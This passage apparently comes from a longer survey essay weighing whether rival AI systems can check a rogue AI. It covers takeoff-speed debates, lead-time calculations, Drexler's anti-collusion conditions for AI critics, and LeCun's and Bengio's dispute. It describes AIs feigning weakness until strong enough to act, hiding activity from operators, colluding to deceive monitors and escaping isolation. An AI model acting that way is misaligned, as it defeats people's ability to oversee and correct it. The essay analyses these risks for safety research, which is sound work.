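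The group measures a jump by the number of years of earlier progress needed to produce the same improvement. Computer chess, for example, had a jump in 2007 worth a little over five years. Jumps worth more than about ten years seem rare on measures that people care about. The group had verified about five such jumps and knew of several other likely ones, though it had not finished looking. It left out a measure's first rise from zero, since every new product does this on some measure.

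AI Impacts then looked for reasons to think that AGI would be an exception. One is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could become a huge number of AGIs almost at once. AI Impacts replied that a new audio player can also spread to millions of machines, but those machines already have a slightly worse one, so the world changes only a little. Copying can magnify a jump that has already happened but does not create one. This matters for the balance-of-power argument because the copying that multiplies a rogue AI would already have multiplied its slightly weaker predecessors.

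Another possible reason is that AI could improve itself. AI Impacts pointed out that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. It would change its view if quantitative models of this particular loop showed very fast growth. The low base rate is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the group called the question open.

### Yudkowsky's reply

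Yudkowsky accepted that breakthroughs have precursors but denied that they need to have much effect. The first nuclear reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became so. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower than the final aircraft. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year before Bitcoin. He thought Christiano was assuming, without argument, that having most of a technology brings a good share of its impact.

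The two men also disagreed about Yudkowsky's old comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano thought it was a weak precedent because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas developers will be trying to make AI useful and will not overlook an easy way to make it ten times better. Yudkowsky replied that it still shows that a small change in design can produce many new abilities at once. Astral Codex Ten agreed with Christiano that the comparison deserves little weight.

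Yudkowsky had three more specific objections, and they affect the idea of a crowded world in different ways.

First, self-improvement may have a threshold, as in his earlier comparison with nuclear physics. After 10,000 generations, a chain reaction with a multiplication factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold. If AI research works like this, the runner-up could have nearly the same design as the leader but far less power. Christiano answered that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was good at it. He expected AI to be about as fast as human researchers when it overtook them, so its impact would then take around a year to double, not weeks.

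Second, the weaker systems may never be deployed. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep many useful AIs out of the economy, so economic output might stay on trend until a system appeared that could ignore the rules. Capability could then grow smoothly while very few AI systems were deployed. Christiano partly agreed. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

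Third, an AI's behaviour can change suddenly even if its abilities grow gradually. A system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to wait, and then to act once it can hide everything. Other systems would still be nearly as capable, but their owners would not have seen the smaller incidents that might have led them to prepare. In the toy model, this lowers the share of defenders that mobilise in time and leaves the rogue's share of capability unchanged.

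Astral Codex Ten judged Christiano's view of self-improvement more likely, because AI was already helping programmers a little and a smooth path from there needs fewer special assumptions than a path with a large gap. That seems fair as a default expectation. But the post also observed that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected steady growth up to the point where Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, so years of steady growth are little evidence of which of them is right.

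### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo granted Christiano's premise of a continuous takeoff but argued that one project might come to dominate anyway. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from a slogan he had heard Christiano use, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. He compared countries across time using chess ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its rivals, so the great powers kept each other in check. But if progress is 10 times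 faster, a 3-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it is 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months would. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

Kokotajlo thought that a leading project could stay ahead even if it could not invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use its own private ideas as well as everything its rivals made public. In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. They stop publishing their work but keep learning from what everyone else publishes, and they live on money from investors or governments.

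Leaks might close the gap, but he expected spying to speed up much less than research, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, but he thought this was because a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

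He also considered whether the other projects could form a coalition, share their work and shut the leader out. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. A successful coalition might also gain a decisive advantage itself. He put the chance that some project could take over at 30% or more, even if Christiano was right about the pace of progress.

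### What a lead in time is worth

A formula makes the objection more precise. If capability doubles every *T* months and one system is *L* months ahead of another, the ratio of their capabilities is

2^(*L*/*T*)

With *T* = 4, a three-month lead makes the leader only 1.7 times as capable as its rival. The table shows the ratios for shorter doubling times and applies them to the toy model, in which one rogue leader faces nine equal rivals, 90% of them reliable and half of those mobilised in time.

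| Doubling time *T* | Leader's capability relative to one rival | Leader's share of the total | Largest attack advantage *k* the rivals can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 2 weeks (*T* = 0.5) | 64 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Ten equal systems could withstand an attack advantage of 4.05. If one system has a three-month lead, that falls to 2.4 when capability doubles every four months. When capability doubles every month, its rivals lose even if defence is almost twice as effective as attack. The lead is three months in every row, and no system has made a sudden jump in capability.

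Christiano's account allows doubling times to get short. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he imagined AI doubling the speed of the whole field's research, then perhaps doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling continued to take half as long as the last, then within about eleven months each would take less than a month. These are doublings of research speed, which need not match doublings of capability, and he offered the numbers only as an illustration. But a takeoff that followed this pattern could be continuous and still reach the lower rows of the table.

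Kokotajlo himself found an important weakness in the formula. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 100 private ideas and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, so the project is a year ahead. If the rivals speed up tenfold, they can find the same 100 ideas in five or six weeks, and the project needs 1,000 private ideas to stay a year ahead.

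The lead *L* tends to shrink when the doubling time *T* does, and if both fall by the same factor, their ratio stays the same. A three-month lead with a four-month doubling time is three-quarters of a doubling, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of only about 1.7. That factor stays the same if the doubling time drops to one month and the lead to about three weeks.

How far the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects to identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. If each project relies entirely on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If the leader instead makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally, and the time gap becomes much smaller.

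He therefore concluded that the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage, which is close to the opposite of his original view. This is good support for Hanson and Christiano, but it depends on most of the acceleration being public. An AI company that uses its best unreleased models for its own research would have a private source. Kokotajlo thought that if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

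Kokotajlo and Christiano also disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he did not think a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company that was taken over by its own AIs and then took over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war, with better technology and perhaps some underhand methods.

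### How close the leading models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at just over three months.

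This looks much more like a crowded race than a runaway. The figures show that no released model stays ahead for long, but they are weaker evidence that no company does. The median describes individual models, and a model's time at the top also ends when its own company releases a better one, even if no rival has caught up.

The gaps are longer for models further behind the frontier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to fourteen. The next table applies the formula to these gaps, assuming they would stay the same if progress sped up.

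| Measured gap | Ratio if *T* = 4 months | Ratio if *T* = 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay at the top, 7 weeks | 1.3 | 3 |
| Open-weight models, 4 months | 2 | 16 |
| Chinese models, 7 months | 3.4 | 128 |

At the slower pace, all of these groups could plausibly contribute to a defence. At the faster pace, only the leading companies could, unless the gaps shrank as Kokotajlo's correction suggests. A world with dozens of AI developers might then have only three or four whose systems could help.

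None of these ratios measures power. No existing capability index converts directly into the ability to win a fight, break into a network or run a government. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was 8 points on Epoch's index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but that does not show how many copies of the weaker model would be needed to stop one copy of the stronger.

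The debate over GPT-3 shows the difficulty. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody had been able to tell from the score when a model would become useful. A small improvement on the test could turn a toy into a working tool, and people learned which improvements did so only afterward. Yudkowsky therefore took little comfort in a smooth trend. Christiano challenged him to name a better measure, such as the money people pay for AI's work, and offered to predict gradual progress on that too. The challenge was reasonable, but takeover depends on whether one system can overpower the others, and nobody can safely wait to observe that.

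### Unreleased models and the systems on guard

Public rankings cover only the models that outsiders can test, and companies may have better ones they have not released. Yudkowsky expected AGI to appear first as a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. If leading companies become more secretive, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, the rankings could show a close race while the real gap widens. Models might also distort the rankings by hiding their abilities. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that doubles in intelligence every six months and needs to be four times as intelligent to build a decisive weapon. If it expects people to shut it down once they realise how capable it is, its best plan is to act less capable for a year.

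Claude Mythos Preview is a mild example of restricted access. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own, selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release. The timing suggests that early access to one model can be valuable, though it doesn't prove that Mythos found all the vulnerabilities. Here the people with early access were defenders, but a rogue copy inside the developer would have had the same head start.

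A rogue AI could be far more capable than the systems guarding against it, even if competing companies were exactly level. Imagine two companies whose best internal models are equally capable. Each company releases a model three months after finishing it, and a power company takes another six months to approve the new version and install it in its security system. If one company's internal model goes rogue, the other company's equally capable model is not guarding anything, and the AI protecting the power grid is nine months behind. The rogue is then nearly five times as capable as the grid's AI if capability doubles every four months, and 512 times as capable if it doubles every month.

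The delays are assumed, and people could shorten them. Developers could give defenders their best models before the public gets them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or use their own unreleased models against a rival's rogue system. Either would bring the defending systems closer to the frontier, though even equally capable systems might not stop an attack. It would also mean giving the newest models access to power grids and other critical systems before their developers have had much chance to find out whether the models are reliable.

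## AI services and rival AIs as mutual checks

If defenders need the newest models, people will have to use very capable systems before they know how far to trust them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who suggested in 1988 that AI systems could control one another, thinks people can do this safely. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes two arguments that readers often confuse. One is that highly capable AI need not be a single mind with its own aims. The other is that even if some very capable systems have bad aims, people can arrange them so that they fail to conspire.

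### General ability without a single mind

Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services* as an alternative to the picture of a dangerous AI as a general agent that rewrites itself, pursues its own goals and becomes far more powerful than anything else. A service is a system, or a combination of systems, that performs a task on request, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. General ability belongs to the whole collection of services. The collection is comprehensive because one of the services is developing new ones, so people can order a system for a job that no existing system can do, and an agent is one of the products they might order.

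He argues that progress could be fast without a self-improving agent. If AI can gradually automate every task that people do, it will gradually automate AI research too, since that consists of such tasks. Better tools then help to make better tools across the whole field, and no system has to modify itself. This is close to what Engelbart hoped for, except that the improvement isn't confined to one team.

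Drexler's main example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe was translation. A perfect translator would need to understand chemistry, sport, history and human motives. Google had already trained one network on twelve language pairs, and it represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. Its knowledge was broad, but it only translated text. Drexler thought that optimisation would usually keep services narrow in this sense, just as nobody designs a racing car to carry a busload of passengers. Developers who want to save computing power and limit side effects have a reason to remove abilities that a task doesn't need.

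He also denied that many services add up to one large agent. People can ask one service a question and then ask its competitor, which would be pointless if both were parts of the same mind. Some services are fixed functions that take an input and return an output, and cannot bargain with other systems or adapt to their aims.

### Dangerous agents as latecomers

Drexler expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, and he thought that good services would make such agents easier to build. Services could also help criminals, or a group of services could interact in ways that made it behave like an agent nobody intended to build. But he claimed that by the time a dangerous agent appeared, people would already have services of similar ability and could have used them to prepare.

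This led Drexler to separate *supercapabilities* from *superpowers*. Nick Bostrom had used "superpower" for an ability, such as hacking or strategic planning, in which one agent substantially exceeds the rest of civilisation combined, so only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. A system that could break into almost any computer in use today would have a hacking supercapability, but it would not have a hacking superpower if equally capable services had already secured those computers.

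In the toy model, this kind of preparation would reduce the attack advantage *k* before there was a rogue AI to exploit it. With no enemy interfering, defenders could also test their designs against imagined attackers much stronger than any they expect to meet, and then build more protection than the tests require.

But neither the order of events nor parity between competitors is guaranteed. Drexler conceded that if private tools drove very fast progress, wide gaps could open between competing groups and leave one leader with most of the capability. Kokotajlo had the same worry about companies that stop publishing. After watching Drexler present these ideas on video, one commenter imagined the United States making a secret advance in hardware and then running services that no other country could run, even if the software leaked. That scenario involves no rogue agent, but somebody could still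 gain a decisive strategic advantage. The services model therefore makes an accidental takeover by one system less likely, but it does much less to check the people who own the services.

### Why one honest system can spoil a conspiracy

Drexler's second argument is about *oracles*, Bostrom's term for AI systems that answer questions and do not act in the world themselves. A common objection to using several superintelligent oracles to check one another is that they would all agree on the same misleading answer. Drexler replied that this kind of collusion depends on conditions that people can largely control:

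| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plan works even if some refuse | The plan fails unless all join |
| Similar systems with shared histories and objectives | Different systems with different histories and opposed objectives |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden |
| All of them know that these conditions hold | They lack much of this knowledge |

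*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) added a sixth condition, that collusion is harder when information can flow between systems only through a few limited channels. Drexler thinks developers have ordinary reasons to choose the right-hand column. Competing systems produce better answers, varied critics catch more mistakes, and a fixed model that starts each problem afresh gives more stable results.

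The condition that everyone must join is the most powerful. A small calculation shows why, though its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that each of *n* critics would independently go along with a lie with probability *q*. The chance that all of them do is

*q*<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 0.9, so that nearly all critics are dishonest, the lie survives ten critics 35% of the time, thirty critics 4% of the time and fifty critics about 0.5% of the time. In the earlier toy model, defenders had to be strong enough to match an attack. Exposing a lie takes information rather than force, so a single honest critic is enough, however weak the honest side is overall.

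The word "independently" matters a great deal. If there is also a probability *s* that a shared flaw makes every critic go along, the lie survives with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*) · *q*<sup>*n*</sup>

With *s* = 0.1, this never falls below 10%, even with a million critics. Past a certain point, adding more critics of the same kind barely helps, and only critics built differently can lower *s*.

In 2025 Drexler also asked what would make collusion a losing strategy for an entirely self-interested AI. Let *G* be what a system gains from a successful conspiracy, *L* what it loses if another system exposes the plan, and *R* its reward for exposing the plan itself. If *p* is the chance that all the others go along, joining pays only when

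*p* > (*R* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose *R* is 10 and *L* is 90. If success is worth 110, a system should join only if it thinks the others are more likely than not to stay silent. If success is worth 910, a 10% chance that they stay silent is enough. Rewards for exposing errors should therefore work much better against a conspiracy to hide sloppy work than against one that could win control of the world.

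Someone must also be able to tell which accusations are true. If each critic independently objects to a good answer 5% of the time, thirty critics will produce at least one false objection to 79% of good answers. People therefore cannot reject every answer that draws a complaint, and dishonest critics could hide a true complaint among false ones. A lone honest critic can spoil a conspiracy only if its evidence is easier to check than the original answer. That is often the case for a mathematical error or a bug, but may not be for a flaw in a long-term economic plan.

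### Replies to the collusion argument

Yudkowsky answered Drexler in an online exchange. He argued that if twenty entities much smarter than people can all get a better outcome by cooperating, there is some hubris in thinking people can get them to betray each other. In the inequality above, *p* depends on what each critic expects the others to do. If they all expect silence, *p* is close to 1 and each does better by staying silent. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest if AIs can easily predict one another or make binding deals.

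Drexler had considered a version of this in 2019. In the worst case, he wrote, each superintelligent system would infer that others like it existed and conclude that it should cooperate with them. He answered that such systems would also infer that the others included specialists, competitors and hostile judges unlike themselves, and would correctly conclude that deception was risky. He agreed with Christiano that the case for robust collusion relies on many unstated assumptions. In the later exchange, he told Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem.

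Nobody has such a theorem, but Drexler has none for his side either, and people who propose to rely on a safety measure normally have to show that it works. The disagreement is partly about what kind of system people will use. Drexler has in mind fixed models that answer one question and keep no memory of it, while Yudkowsky has in mind agents with lasting goals that depend on what happens after the question is answered.

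Other readers took positions in between. One found Drexler convincing but thought his approach needed careful design and many systems. This reader expected the probability of collusion between only two debaters with no constraints to approach 1 as they became superintelligent. Another thought the conditions were practical, but that ordinary developers wouldn't make the effort to meet them unless worry about collusion became widespread.

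Drexler's wording has become slightly more cautious. In 2019 he wrote that any one critic "could" disrupt a deception, but in 2025 he wrote that any one "might". In the later version, he also describes the method as building on imperfect alignment in the individual systems. This requirement is modest, but it means the argument no longer starts from systems that might all be wholly dishonest.

### Whether agents outcompete services

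In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding law as they do. His main objection to the services model was that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, and also hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

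He gave several reasons to expect unified agents to outcompete separate services. Many tasks do not split neatly into parts. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on much of what he knew, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Systems that learned a whole task at once were already outperforming systems that people had divided into modules. Different jobs also use many of the same mental abilities, so building those abilities once, in a system that can pick up new tasks quickly, may be more efficient than training a new service for each job.

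Ngo also thought commercial pressure might turn a collection of services into an agent. If one AI gives strategic advice that a chief executive cannot improve on, and another carries it out better than the staff can, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. It may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. The service that coordinates the others poses a related problem, since it would need the broad knowledge and long-term planning that services were supposed to avoid.

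Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in 2022 that dividing AI into separate silos avoids the central difficulty without solving it. Either the systems lack the heart of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one silo contains enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem.

In an online discussion, Drexler replied that this objection confuses the services model with his argument about collusion, which does not assume that anyone limits the systems' intelligence. He claims only that the systems would find it hard to conspire under conditions that are natural to set up, even if every silo contained a superintelligence.

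This is a good answer to Soares, but it weakens the case for the services model, which was supposed to make dangerous agents unnecessary. If the useful services themselves contain general intelligence with uncertain aims, that reassurance is gone and safety depends on the collusion argument, which covers systems that give answers and not agents that are free to act. People would still have to use those answers to build defences before somebody released an unconstrained agent. Drexler accepts this. When Yudkowsky asked what such systems could do that would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later, Drexler said they could help to design and build a defensively stable world in which defenders moved first and controlled most of the physical resources.

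### After large language models

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's 2019 report. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and concluded that its abstract model still fitted well, although the technology differed greatly from anything he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

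He saw this as partly good news. Developers could adapt a general model to a narrow role through further training or instructions, so generality made specialisation easier. Language models had also learned a great deal about the world without acting in it. Ngo had written in 2019 that many researchers expected general AI to come from training agents in simulated worlds, but at first it did not develop that way.

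Elsewhere in the reassessment, Drexler wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a single general system would be more complicated than a set of services. General agents now seemed easier to develop than he had thought, and he thought people would probably build them. He called the update "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many human characters could also act out a dangerous agent if someone prompted it to.

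Today's agent products fit Drexler's view of how people use AI better than his view of how companies build it. Customers mostly give an agent a particular job, such as fixing a program, and it stops when the job is done. Its weights usually stay the same while it works, so learning and acting remain largely separate, as he expected. But the same general model often does many different jobs, which supports Ngo's point about shared abilities. Companies also compete to sell agents that work for longer with less supervision, and some keep notes between sessions. Longer tasks and lasting memory move agents away from the single decisions, made without memory of earlier ones, that Drexler thought would prevent collusion.

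The attack on Hugging Face showed that a narrow assignment doesn't guarantee narrow behaviour either. Drexler treated limits on what a system can learn and whom it can contact as a natural advantage of digital systems, but OpenAI's test agents got around their isolation, which counts against that assumption. The incident doesn't test his full argument, because nobody had given the agents the different histories and opposed objectives he recommends.

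Drexler suggested in 2023 that developers could make systems diverse through training, further adjustment or different instructions. These methods are not equally good. Two copies of one model with different instructions may have opposed roles, but they share any flaw in the weights, which keeps *s* high in the formula for critics. Models from separate companies should share fewer flaws, unless the companies used similar methods and data.

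### Voluntary exchange among rivals

Drexler's oracles are components that people arrange, whereas the Foresight Institute's chapter on the US Constitution is about AIs that own things, make contracts and pursue their own goals in the open. The chapter is from *Gaming the Future*, in which Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence that serves human interests fairly well. It combines the knowledge of people and institutions that want different things, and it has no overall goal that everyone must agree on. *Gaming the Future* proposes adding AIs to this arrangement instead of building one AI to replace it.

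The book's central rule is voluntary exchange. People normally accept a deal only if they expect it to leave them better off by their own standards, so a world where all dealings are voluntary should tend to improve for everyone. On this view, an AI's desire for resources is harmless as long as it can get them only by offering something in return. The danger comes from force and theft, so the book relies on computer security that holds no matter how intelligent the attacker is, and on physical defences in which many parties watch one another. Each participant must also stay small relative to the rest of the world, because one that grows to a comparable size no longer needs the rules.

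The book also argues against trying to build a single supreme AI, even a well-designed one meant to save the world, because the attempt could start a war before the system exists. A nuclear power that believes a rival is about to gain permanent control of the world has a reason to attack first, even if the rival's AI could never have worked.

Critics doubt that rules for voluntary exchange would protect people from much more capable partners. One pointed out that human trade has been wonderful for humans and terrible for orangutans, which cannot take part in it. The book attributes humanity's treatment of other animals to the lack of voluntary arrangements between species, and expresses the hope that people can set such boundaries with AIs before it is too late. It also appeals to comparative advantage, the economists' argument for trade between unequal partners, which Yudkowsky disputed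 in his debate with Hanson. Even if that argument holds, it does not guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. If an AI can do an hour of a person's work for a cent's worth of electricity, nobody will pay the person more than a cent for it, even though the trade is voluntary.

Another critic noted that the US Constitution works partly because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AIs might cooperate with each other much better than with people, which might leave humans in the position of pet cats. Cats are very successful at getting humans to feed them, but they have no way to influence humans' coordinated decision to neuter them. The book describes an experiment in which one AI passed inside information about Microsoft to another by hiding it in a remark about the weather. The constitutional model could still work, but only if the institutions remain rivals even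 when an agreement between them would suit them all.

### Identity and reputation

The writer David Brin instead proposed, in *Wired* in 2023, giving AIs individual identities so that they could hold one another to account. People already control powerful individuals partly in this way, since rivals of a dishonest lawyer or banker can gain by exposing the dishonesty and damaging that person's reputation.

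Reliable identities help others punish the AI that cheated, even though software can copy itself, change its name or disappear. Suppose an AI earns 10 a month from honest business and expects to continue for fifty months, but could gain 100 by cheating once. If others would then refuse to deal with it, it would lose the 500 it expected to earn, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If it can pay 5 to return under a new name, it has little reason to be honest.

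Reputation deters an AI only while it still needs people or other systems to deal with it. A rogue that expects to win control of the world would not be deterred by the prospect of losing customers afterwards. Accountability could still help against such a rogue if rivals noticed theft, fraud or illegal purchases of computing power while it was preparing, and reported them to somebody with the power to act.

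Drexler, the authors of *Gaming the Future* and Brin all want AIs to check other AIs, but each needs them to be separate in a different way:

| | Drexler on collusion | *Gaming the Future* | Brin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be separate | How systems are made and what they know | What they want and own | Which system did what |
| Memory of past dealings | Makes collusion easier | Helps in enforcing contracts | Necessary for reputation |
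| A thousand copies of one model | Little better than one critic if they share a flaw | Separate players only if their interests conflict | Separate if each answers for its own acts |

These requirements partly conflict. Brin's proposal needs AI systems that last, remember and observe one another's conduct, but Drexler lists repeated, observable decisions among the conditions that make collusion easier. A reputation for keeping promises helps conspirators find reliable partners as much as it helps honest traders. The contracts in *Gaming the Future* have the same drawback, because an AI that can prove to a human that it will keep an agreement can usually prove the same to another AI.

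People could use isolated systems without lasting memory to answer questions, and named, accountable ones to do business. But the agents now on sale increasingly use the same model for both jobs. A company that gives its agent a lasting memory and a public record makes the agent easier to hold to account, but gives up some of the protection that Drexler hoped to get from systems that have little information about each other.

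## "Good AI will stop bad AI" since 2022

Drexler, Brin and *Gaming the Future* described in some detail how AI systems might check one another. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a much shorter version of the idea reached the public, that good AI will stop bad AI. Scientists, investors and executives have used it to answer calls to slow AI down, usually without explaining why the good AI would stay good.

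### Two claims in one slogan

The slogan combines two claims. The *misuse claim* is that AI helps defend against people who use AI to do harm, such as criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. The *rogue claim* is that AI helps defend against an AI with aims of its own. The physicist Max Tegmark illustrated the difference in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian news site, before a public debate on AI risk in Toronto in June 2023. He imagined a superintelligent AI that always obeys its owner, who wants to kill as many people as possible. He said that the human would be unaligned in that case, not the AI.

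The number of well-meaning people supports the claim that good AI will stop misuse much better than the claim that it will stop rogue AI, because well-meaning owners help only to the extent that their AIs obey them. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people each own an equally capable AI and that 990 of them mean well. If every AI does what its owner wants, the good side outnumbers the bad by 99 to 1. Now suppose that 30% of the AIs in each group pursue their own aims. The well-meaning owners then control 693 AIs and the malicious owners 7, while 300 obey nobody, including 297 that belong to well-meaning people. If the other 307 AIs acted together against the 693, the good side's advantage would be only about 2.3 to 1.

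### LeCun's AI police

Yann LeCun became one of the slogan's best-known defenders while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both came to think that AI might cause human extinction. LeCun told The Hub that bad actors might have powerful AI, but that good people would have more powerful AI because they were more numerous and better funded. He pointed out that social media companies already relied heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

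LeCun's claim that good AI would stop bad AI was about misuse. He had other reasons for not worrying about rogue AI. He thought people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees but unlike orangutans. He expected engineers to build machines without this drive, starting with systems much less intelligent than humans, testing them in isolation and improving them gradually. If engineers could not make such systems safe, he said, they would not build them. He compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI in 2023 to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had a working design.

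LeCun also made the claim about rogue AI. In online discussions he compared the defending AIs to a police force rather than an army, with authority over AI systems but not over people. One reader thought he meant a specialised AI that would keep a single other AI in check, while another thought he meant something like today's international policing, which is moderately difficult to evade. On either reading, the comparison overlooks how much harm a single failure could do. Society survives the many crimes that even a good police force misses, but it would be little comfort if AI police stopped 99 out of 100 attempted takeovers.

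The researcher Luke Muehlhauser's website quotes an older, explicitly half-joking comment that people could answer a malevolent AGI by building a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. According to the comment, the narrow AI would win with equal computing power because it could devote everything to the fight, while the AGI would also have to spend resources on taking over the world. The argument has some merit, since if the AGI spends a fifth of its resources on protecting itself, the narrow AI has a five-to-one advantage. But people would have to know where the AGI was, and specialised systems do best when the task stays the same. An AGI under attack could change the task by moving to other computers or persuading people to protect it.

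LeCun also argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in 2023. He suggested that people could control AI much as corporate law controls companies, which are already more capable than any individual. Yudkowsky answered that adding people helps much more with some tasks than with others. All of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one man with a spear, but the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a large group led by four grandmasters. One reader objected that chess allows only one move at a time, whereas most work in the real economy is more like the spear battle because more people can do more things at once. Defence against a rogue AI probably includes both kinds of task. A thousand weaker AIs could inspect a thousand networks at the same time, but they might all miss a plan that only a more capable system would understand.

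Critics did not find corporate law a reassuring precedent either. The East India Company, one of the first large corporations, raised armies and came to rule a substantial share of the world's population before laws were in place to restrain it.

### Bengio's reply to the numbers argument

Bengio gave the most direct reply in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay in which he mentions his many debates with LeCun. Some people argue that if everyone had their own AGI, the good AIs would win because there are more good people than bad ones. Bengio answered that an owner's goodwill might not be enough to make an AI behave well.

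Bengio argued that a well-meaning owner could end up with a dangerous AI without anyone having designed it to be malevolent. He considered an AI given a goal *G* and a safety rule *S*, which people have to write in ordinary, imprecise language. If the AI can easily achieve *G* without violating any reasonable reading of *S*, there is no problem. If achieving both is difficult, the AI has to search for a solution, and it is likely to find one that obeys the letter of *S* but not its spirit, as lawyers might find a loophole in a tax law. Governments keep amending laws as companies find loopholes, but Bengio doubted that people would get many chances to correct the rules for a superintelligent AI.

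Bengio also doubted that a majority of good AIs could always defeat a minority of rogues. A rogue could choose the attack that most favours the attacker, and his main example was a biological weapon. It could develop one in secret and release it everywhere at once, before defenders had a cure. People seldom use such weapons in war, largely because the pathogen may mutate and kill their own side. This risk would not deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity.

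LeCun told The Hub that only people with bad intentions have an incentive to build dangerous machines, because customers will not want such machines. Bengio answered such arguments by citing fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Companies can profit from a product while other people bear much of the harm, and developers who are unsure about a risk can easily convince themselves that they will solve it in time.

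LeCun's own view of the technology raises another difficulty. In the same interview, he called language models such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. He expected more controllable systems to replace them and had proposed a design, but said he did not know whether it would work because nobody had built it. More than three years later, the leading AI systems are still language models. LeCun's reasons for expecting obedient machines therefore do not apply to the systems companies now use, or to those they would currently have to use to police rogue AI.

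### Andreessen's tools for defence

The investor Marc Andreessen made a more sweeping case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He considered five risks often attributed to AI and rejected four, including the risk that it will kill everyone. He accepted the risk that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, in a passage included in Marginal Revolution's extract, *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023). He did not think a ban could prevent this, because AI consists of mathematics and code, which are far easier to get than plutonium.

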